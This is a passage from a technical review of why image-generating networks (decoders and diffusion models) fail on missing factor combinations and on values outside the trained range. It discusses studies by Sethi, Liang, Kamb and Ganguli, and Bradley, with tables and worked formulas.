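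A developer can't tell which designs will work outside the trained range by testing them inside it. Sethi and colleagues pooled 103 trained models and fitted a linear regression to their accuracy outside the range. The factor and the design choices together explained 54.0% of the variation. Adding each model's in-range accuracy, measured between the trained values, raised this only to 55.3%. One reason is that most in-range scores are at or near 100%, so they vary too little to be useful predictors. A harder in-range test, with wider gaps or stricter tolerances, might be more informative.

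### Damage to the other factors

When only one factor in a request is out of range, the others should ideally stay correct. Sethi and colleagues tested this in models trained on images that varied in size, position and shape, and for one model also in colour. Training used radii up to 14, and the tests used 16 and 18. Training used x positions up to 7 pixels right of the middle, and the test used 14. On unseen combinations of trained values, accuracy was at least 97.9% for every factor.

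| Model | Out of range | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three factors, run 1 | size | 37.6% | 100% | 100% | – |
| three factors, run 2 | size | 37.2% | 100% | 100% | – |
| four factors | size | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| three factors, run 1 | position | 30.9% | 0% | 20.4% | – |
| three factors, run 2 | position | 84.7% | 0% | 59.9% | – |
| four factors | position | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

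Asking for a size outside the trained range affects only the size, but asking for a position outside it also makes size and shape less accurate, by very different amounts in the two runs of the same model. Models trained on pairs of factors behaved the same way. With an out-of-range position, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 33.0%, while colour accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

This asymmetry could mean that the network's internal code for position is entangled with its codes for size and shape. A simpler explanation is that a failure in position often breaks the object, while a failure in size leaves it whole. A circle of the wrong size is still in the right place and has a recognizable shape. A broken object has the wrong area and no clear shape, whatever the network encodes internally, but its average colour can still be right, which would explain why colour stays accurate.

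Malformed objects account for many of the shape errors, but not all of them. In the four-factor model, 65% of the samples with an out-of-range position contained a malformed object that matched no shape, and only 32.0% had the right shape, so almost all the shape errors were of this kind. In the second three-factor run, only 13% of the samples were malformed but 40% had the wrong shape, so roughly a quarter must have contained a recognizable object of the wrong shape. These errors are harder to attribute to the scoring, and suggest that an unfamiliar position can interfere with the choice of shape itself.

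### Limits of the evidence

The pass rates depend heavily on where each test stops. For the same models, ending the size test at radius 25 instead of 30 raises the pass rate from about 52% to 78%. A statement such as "all runs succeed up to 4 pixels above the range" is therefore more useful than the average pass rate.

Strict thresholds also hide partial success. Suppose a model asked for radius 28 draws a circle of radius 26. The image fails with an overlap of 86%, just as it would if the model had repeated radius 20, with an overlap of 51%. The size models had higher overlap scores than the nearest-training rule at every tested radius except 1, including those where every run failed, which suggests that their circles still tracked the requested radius, though not closely enough to pass.

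Yue and Vance show how to measure this for counts. They generated images from the same starting noise, changing only the number in the prompt. Among pairs of images with different counts, they measured how often the larger request produced more objects. A model whose output didn't depend on the requested number would score about 50%. For requests between 12 and 25, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 57% and Qwen-Image 78%. An exact-match score can't reliably distinguish a model that follows the number loosely from one that doesn't follow it at all, because even a simulated model that followed it loosely was exactly right only 5% to 7% of the time. The same test would show whether the count models of Sethi and colleagues that fail on 8 and 9 at least produce more circles for 9 than for 8.

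It is also uncertain how far these results apply to realistic pictures. When Sethi and colleagues added textured backgrounds and shading, accuracy outside the range fell from 77.3% to 56.9% for size and rose from 66.0% to 86.3% for rotation, though the increase is within the variation between runs. They also prompted eight pretrained text-to-image models to draw red circles and arrows. The best, FLUX.2 klein, placed 89.4% of the circles in the right part of the image, but none of the eight followed the requested size better than chance. When the requested diameter grew by 10 pixels, the drawn diameter grew by less than 1 pixel on average. This fits better with the results for text encoders, in which a model could draw a size well but still not respond correctly to a sentence that named it. It can't be counted as a failure of extrapolation, because the training data of these models are unknown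 and may include circles of every size.

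## Why the models fail: blending remembered images

Accuracy measures how often a model fails, and the wrong images can help explain why. In 2025, Liang and colleagues studied the wrong images produced by their single-pass decoders. These decoders use no random noise or repeated steps, so their errors are easier to trace than a diffusion model's.

### Several spots instead of one

Liang and colleagues gave the decoders x and y in separate input units and tried several ways of encoding them. In the bump code, each coordinate had 28 units, and a value activated a small group of neighbouring units. In the ramp code, each coordinate had a single unit, whose activity grew with the value. The training positions formed a square ring around an empty centre. Every x and every y occurred somewhere in the ring, so to draw a spot in the centre, a decoder needed only to combine x and y values it had already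 seen.

With every code, the decoders drew several spots when asked for one in the centre. The spots lay in the trained ring, in line with the requested x or y. Fully connected networks failed in a similar way, so convolution can't be the only cause.

For the bump code, Liang and colleagues found that the decoder's output $D$ for a missing pair is roughly the sum of two other outputs:

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar y) + D(\bar x, y)$$

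Here $x$ and $y$ are the codes of the two coordinates, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their averages over the training data. An averaged bump code has weak activity in many units, so the input $(x, \bar y)$ specifies x but not y. The decoder therefore produces remembered spots with the requested x. The second term adds remembered spots with the requested y, so the result is a superposition of training images.

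The formula makes sense only for codes that spread a coordinate over many units. In the ramp code, the average y is the middle of the canvas, so for a request at the exact centre, all three inputs would be identical and the formula would equate an image with twice itself. Decoders with the ramp code also drew several spots, so the formula describes the failure for one kind of code but doesn't fully explain it.

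### A kernel that matches either coordinate

Liang and colleagues also describe the failure with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two requests are. Let $\kappa_x$ be 1 if the two requests have the same x and 0 otherwise, and define $\kappa_y$ in the same way for y. The kernel is

$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x\kappa_y$$

It equals 1 if either coordinate matches. The last term prevents a double count when both do.

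Take a 3 × 3 grid in which training covers every position except the middle one, (2, 2). For a request at (2, 2), the kernel gives the trained positions these values:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **y = 2** | 1 | missing | 1 |
| **y = 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four training images match, so each gets a weight of 1/4. A network that blended its remembered images with these weights would draw four faint spots around an empty centre. If the kernel required both coordinates to match, all eight values would be zero and the network would have nothing to blend.

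The same weights do less harm to crosses. The next table gives the darkness of each cell, with 1 for black and stripes one cell wide:

| Cell | Correct spot | Blend of four spots | Correct cross | Blend of four crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| each of the four sides | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| each of the four corners | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The blended cross is faint and has extra lines, but it would still pass the darkest-pixel test. A network could therefore score well on crosses and fail on spots even though it blends remembered images in both cases.

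To test the kernel, Liang and colleagues measured how much the images generated for missing positions overlap with those generated for trained positions. The pattern of overlaps resembles the kernel, more clearly with the bump code than with the ramp code. They show the two patterns side by side but do not quantify the match.

The comparison also leaves the role of distance unclear. On a 5 × 5 grid with only (3, 3) missing, the kernel gives (3, 1) and (3, 2) the same weight, because both have the requested x. But Liang and colleagues describe the network as looking up images with a similar x and the closest y, which would favour (3, 2). Measuring the darkness of each extra spot would show which description is more accurate.

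They call the kernel "factorized" because it compares x and y separately, but we can infer little about composition from this label. Their appendix measures factorization by how many products of an x term and a y term a kernel needs, with one product as the ideal. A strict lookup table, which responds only when both coordinates match, needs exactly one product, $\kappa_x\kappa_y$, so it counts as perfectly factorized even though it can't produce any new pair of coordinates.

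### How separate codes become mixed

The decoders start with separate codes and end with images that ignore the separation, so something must change in between. Liang and colleagues tracked this with the metric tensor, which describes how a layer's activity responds to small changes in the request. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of each unit's activity with respect to x and y. The metric tensor is

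$$g = J^{\mathsf T}J = \begin{pmatrix} g_{xx} & g_{xy} \\ g_{xy} & g_{yy} \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry $g_{xx}$ is the squared length of the change that x causes, and $g_{yy}$ is the same for y. The entry $g_{xy}$ is zero if the two changes are at right angles. The factorization score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}$$

Suppose a layer has two units. A small step in x changes their activity in the proportions (2, 1), and an equal step in y changes it in the proportions (1, 2). Then $g_{xx} = 4 + 1 = 5$, $g_{yy} = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $g_{xy} = 2 + 2 = 4$, so the score is $1 - 4/10 = 0.6$. If the step in y had instead changed their activity in the proportions (−1, 2), $g_{xy}$ would be zero and the score would be 1.

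Liang and colleagues found that the score fell gradually from layer to layer with both the bump code and the ramp code. Linear models that predicted x and y from a layer's activity also became less accurate with depth. The score dropped more sharply in shallow networks with the ramp code. They suggest that these networks distort the code more because they have to expand two numbers into a whole image in very few steps.

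The score can be high even when a layer mixes x and y completely. It never falls below 0.5, even if x and y change the layer in exactly the same way and all the entries of $g$ are equal. It is higher if they act in the same direction but one has a much stronger effect. For example, if x acts ten times as strongly as y, then $g_{xx} = 100$, $g_{yy} = 1$ and $g_{xy} = 10$, which gives a score of 0.90.

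A correct image of a spot, however, has a score of almost exactly 1, because the spot is symmetric and so moving it sideways and moving it down change its pixels in orthogonal ways. A low average score in the final layer must therefore come mostly from positions where the image is wrong, so it is a measure of the failure rather than an explanation for it. A fall in the middle layers is more informative, but Liang and colleagues did not test whether changing the score directly would change the images.

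### The argument from the hole

Liang and colleagues argue that training mixes the initially separate codes for x and y because of the shape of the data. The possible requests fill a whole square, but the training images form a surface with a hole in the middle. Each layer moves the square a little closer to that surface. A smooth map can't turn a full square into a ring without tearing or severe distortion, so the layers have to warp the coordinates, which mixes x with y.

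The area element $\sqrt{\det g}$ measures how much a layer stretches a small square of requests. In the two-unit example, it is $\sqrt{5 \times 5 - 4 \times 4} = 3$, compared with 5 when the two changes are at right angles. Plots of the area element showed strong distortion in deeper layers, especially in the missing region.

This argument doesn't explain why the network fails to put a correct spot in the centre. The decoder never receives the missing requests during training, so its training inputs have the same hole as its training images. Nothing in the loss requires the network to map those requests into the ring instead of the centre.

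Other results suggest that the hole is not the main cause. When the missing region is in a corner, the training positions form an L shape, which has no hole, but ordinary decoders still fail there. The fully connected and convolutional networks both failed, but they distorted the missing region in opposite directions.

In an experiment with a single factor, Liang and colleagues rotated one handwritten digit, a "4", and trained a decoder to draw it from the sine and cosine of the angle, leaving out angles between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, the decoder drew something very close to a pixel-by-pixel blend of the images at 160° and 200°. But UMAP plots of its layers showed a smooth ring with little distortion. This suggests that a decoder can blend remembered images without visibly distorting its internal representation, although UMAP can hide distortions.

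### Drawing the stripes inside the network

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the decoders compose: adding single stripes to the training data, or changing the network without changing the data.

In the modified network, each of the 28 values of x and the 28 values of y has its own map, a 28 × 28 grid of learned numbers with the same layout as the image. The network looks up the map for the requested x and the map for the requested y, and further layers turn the two into the final image. Each map $W$ is a sum of simple patterns:

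$$W_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{r} v_i^{(n)}\,\lambda^{(n)}\,u_j^{(n)}$$

Each pattern is the product of a column profile $v$ and a row profile $u$, with strength $\lambda$. The map's effective rank is the number of patterns with substantial strength.

Two penalties then shape the maps during training. The entropy penalty applies to the shares $\tilde\lambda^{(n)}$, the squared strengths divided by their sum:

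$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\eta_1 \sum_n \tilde\lambda^{(n)} \ln \tilde\lambda^{(n)}$$

The constant $\eta_1$ sets the weight of the penalty. Leaving it aside, two equally strong patterns cost 0.69, while two patterns with strengths 1 and 0.1 cost only 0.06. The penalty thus favours maps with a single dominant pattern. The variance penalty adds up the variances of the entries in each profile, which favours flat profiles:

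$$L_{\text{var}} = \eta_2 \sum_n \left[\operatorname{Var}(v^{(n)}) + \operatorname{Var}(u^{(n)})\right]$$

Liang and colleagues trained many networks with each combination of penalties and compared their errors on trained and missing positions:

| Penalties | Error on trained positions | Error on missing positions |
|---|---|---|
| none | lowest | highest |
| entropy only | not singled out | slightly better than with none |
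| variance only | higher | much better |
| both | low | lowest |

The arithmetic of the maps suggests that the variance penalty matters more because it differs between a stripe and a spot. Both need only one pattern, so the entropy penalty is the same for each. A vertical stripe is a flat column profile times a sharply peaked row profile, and a spot is the product of two peaked profiles. If a peaked profile of length 1 has all its weight in one of the 28 entries, its variance is about 0.035, so the variance penalty is about 0.035 for a stripe and 0.07 for a spot.

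The variance penalty also extends each stripe across the missing region. In the ring, a spot at x = 14 occurs only above and below the hole. The map for x = 14 could reproduce all these images with a stripe that has a gap in the middle, and filling the gap would not change the image error. But a gap of 8 of the 28 rows makes the column profile uneven, with a variance of about 0.01, compared with zero for an unbroken stripe. The penalty thus pushes the network to continue the stripe through rows where it has no training images. In the published examples, the unpenalized network's maps lose their signal in the missing region, while the penalized network's maps show clear bands.

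### Why the pixel layout helps

Liang and colleagues conclude that separate codes help only if the network turns them into a form that matches the output image. Convolution probably explains why. Once a vertical and a horizontal stripe are in the same layout as the image, the remaining task is local: make each pixel dark where both stripes are dark. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so a rule it learns in the ring also works in the hole.

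Abstract codes don't provide this shortcut, because unit 14 of the x code and unit 14 of the y code have no place on the canvas until the network assigns them one. The training data don't include the correct image for that pair. The network has learned what to draw for x = 14 with other values of y, so it uses those images instead.

The pixel layout is not sufficient, however, because the network without penalties also had a 28 × 28 map for each value and still had the highest error on missing positions. It seems the maps must also contain complete stripes. A further test would be to replace the convolutional layers after the maps with fully connected ones. If the explanation above is correct, the network should fail again even with perfect stripes, because it would have to learn the crossing rule separately at each pixel.

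The remedy also depends on knowing that a given x looks the same at every y, a property that the variance penalty builds into the network. There is no obvious equivalent for factors such as the size and angle of an arrow, which don't correspond to the rows and columns of the canvas. Liang and colleagues don't claim that their method works for all factors, and they mention standard collections of more natural images as a next step. The penalized network also succeeded with a missing corner, so the method doesn't need trained positions on every side of the gap.

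### Do diffusion models blend images too?

The 2025 study trained no diffusion models. Liang and colleagues cite their own workshop paper as evidence that diffusion models combine several remembered spots when asked for a missing one. But the workshop paper describes something different:

| | Decoders, 2025 | Diffusion models, workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| When several spots appeared | after training | early in training |
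| Requested positions | missing from training | present in training |
| Where the spots were | in line with the requested x or y | in wrong places, with no alignment reported |

The diffusion models' early errors show only that the network had not yet learned to draw exactly one spot. Missing combinations can't have caused these errors, because the training data contained every requested position.

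In that paper, Liang and colleagues did cut a central hole in the training data, and the models performed almost as well with 10% of the data missing as with 3.5%. The scoring program's fallback to the centroid can't explain this success, because the larger hole is about 10 pixels wide and the centroid of four evenly placed spots would pass for at most 16% of requests there.

The later tests with square gaps are more relevant. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy on spots fell as the missing square grew, and a model that blends remembered images would show the same drop. But accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a failed image contains several faint spots, one spot in the wrong place, or nothing. Publishing the failed images from the existing models, or counting the spots in them, would show which of these happened.

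Two other comparisons suggest that diffusion models don't always blend. When trained only on single stripes, the diffusion model drew one of the two requested stripes, whereas the decoder drew both. The decoder blended the digit across a gap of 40°, while one of the diffusion models of Sethi and colleagues drew arrows correctly across a gap of 61°, even though both networks received the sine and cosine of the angle. This second comparison shows that leaving out a range of angles doesn't always cause blending, but the tasks and networks differ in other ways, so the difference may not be due to diffusion.

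Blending may still explain some of those models' failures. Some rotation runs drew X-shaped blobs near 0°, and overlaying arrows at 45° and 315°, the edges of the gap, would also form an X. A simple test would be to compare the blobs pixel by pixel with such a blend, as Liang and colleagues did for the digit.

### From whole images to patches

Theory gives a reason to expect diffusion models to select among remembered images more often than they blend them. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a model that has learned the exact noise estimate for a finite training set, without a condition. At each step, denoising pulls the noised image $x_t$ towards each training image $I_i$ with the weight

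$$W_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,I_i\rVert^2 \,/\, 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,I_j\rVert^2 \,/\, 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}$$

Suppose that $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ and that the squared distances to two training images are 10 and 11. The weights are then 73% and 27%, so the next step moves $x_t$ mainly towards the first image. If the squared distances become 10 and 14 at a similar noise level, the weights are 98% and 2%. Small differences grow in this way until the process ends at a single training image. A decoder has no such feedback because it produces its image in one step.

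Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must depart from the exact estimate. Kamb and Ganguli propose two reasons. A convolutional network computes the estimate at each pixel from a limited neighbourhood, and it applies the same computation at every pixel. In their theory, the distances in the formula therefore cover only a small patch around each pixel, and each pixel has its own set of weights. The model can then copy distant parts of the canvas from different training images, producing a mosaic of patches that fit together locally but may never have occurred together in one image.

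The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the theory allows any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. A huge number of new images meet this condition, whereas the exact estimate could produce only the two training images.

The theory also predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the patch size at each noise level to match trained convolutional models, then gave their formula and the models the same starting noise. On four standard image collections, the median $r^2$ between the formula's predictions and the models' outputs was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted models. The theory reproduced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many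 legs form elsewhere.

If distant patches develop independently, nothing ensures that the canvas contains exactly one spot, which could explain why the models draw two or none. The darkness of the spots would distinguish a mosaic of patches from a blend. Each patch in a mosaic is a full-strength copy, so four spots would all be black, whereas blending four equally weighted images would produce four spots at quarter strength.

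For a missing corner, the prediction depends on whether the network has information about where each pixel is on the canvas. If it doesn't, a patch can come from anywhere in the training images, and a spot can appear in the corner as easily as elsewhere. If it does, a patch can come only from the same place in the training images. Deep inside the corner, all those patches are white, so the model would leave the corner blank. Kamb and Ganguli found that the version with movable patches usually fitted best, but the fixed version better described a U-Net trained on faces, where eyes and mouths always appear in about the same places.

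The theory applies only loosely to the spot experiments. It doesn't account for the two requested coordinates, and the U-Net of Liang and colleagues contains attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image. For a U-Net with attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77 on one collection, still well above the 0.48 for a model that reproduces whole training images. Kamb and Ganguli observed that attention often seemed to turn a loose mosaic into a coherent object. In the spot task, it could help the network draw exactly one spot.

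### When each request affects only part of the image

Bradley extends the idea of locality to conditional models, in which the noise estimate at a pixel can depend on few other pixels and few parts of the condition. Bradley proves that the exact estimate has this sparse form if and only if each part of the condition controls its own set of pixels, independently of the rest, and these sets don't overlap. A network that learns this estimate can handle a new combination of requests by treating each one as it did in training.

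The theorem applies to a scene with several separate objects, but not to the position of a single spot, because x and y control the same pixels and no division of the canvas can separate them. Locality might therefore explain how a model draws four objects after training on three, but not how it combines a known x with a known y.

Bradley's experiments are still relevant to the pixel-layout explanation. They use diffusion models, and they compare a condition laid out like the image (the grid) with one that is not (the list of coordinates). The table shows the largest number of objects up to which each model succeeded at least some of the time. The last column is for the network that Bradley rebuilt to depend only on nearby pixels and locations:

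| Objects per training image | Grid condition | List condition | Rebuilt local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The grid has a clear advantage when training images contain several objects, which supports the idea that a picture-like condition helps. But when every training image contained one object, as in the first row, even the grid model could not draw two. The diffusion model trained on single stripes had the same problem. The rebuilt network could draw up to five objects after the same kind of training because its structure already treated distant requests as independent.

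Bradley also measured the noise levels at which the requests affect the output. At high noise, the grid model depended mainly on nearby marks, while the failing models either did not use the requests or depended on several distant ones. At low noise, all the models relied on nearby pixels and hardly used the condition. Across several models and stages of training, those with more local dependence on the condition could also draw more additional objects. The number and location of the objects therefore seem to be set early in denoising, so a search for blending in the spot models should start there.

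Text prompts may not produce this kind of locality. Bradley gave SDXL a prompt that specified where to put a horse, a dog and a cat, then removed one word at a time. Each word influenced different parts of the image almost equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places.

### Missing combinations and missing values

A missing combination and a value beyond the trained range are different problems, and most of the explanations apply to only one of them:

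| Explanation | Missing combination | Value beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| blending images that share a coordinate | observed in decoders, untested in diffusion models | doesn't apply to the new value, which no training image has |
| mixing of factors in later layers | accompanies failure in decoders, but may not cause it | can't explain failure on a single factor |
| assembling local patches | can explain extra or missing objects | could allow limited success |
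| poor noise estimates where data are thin | applies | applies |

The last explanation is the most general. Soiffer and colleagues found that when the target lies where training data are sparse, errors in the learned estimates can matter more than flaws in the sampling method. In one test, a correction to the sampling left the error at 0.11 when the estimates were exact, but raised it from 0.39 to 2.82 when they were learned. This explains why such requests go wrong, but does not predict whether the result will be a blend, a misplaced spot or a blank canvas.

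Blending is limited beyond the trained range because an average of images can darken only pixels that are dark in at least one of them. If all the training circles have the same centre and a radius of at most 20, no average of them contains a circle of radius 24. All three of Sethi and colleagues' size models drew that circle correctly, so they must have done more than average remembered images.

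Patches are less restrictive. Over a stretch of 5 pixels, the edge of a circle bends away from a straight line by 0.16 pixels if the radius is 20 and by 0.13 pixels if it is 24. These edges look almost identical, so a model could build a slightly larger circle by moving pieces of edge from its training images outwards. If it repeated the flattest pieces too often, the circle would begin to look square, as the oversized circles did. This is only a conjecture for those models, since they are transformers, which lack the built-in locality of a convolutional network. Measuring which pixels and which parts of the condition affect their noise estimates, as Bradley did, would show whether they learned locality.
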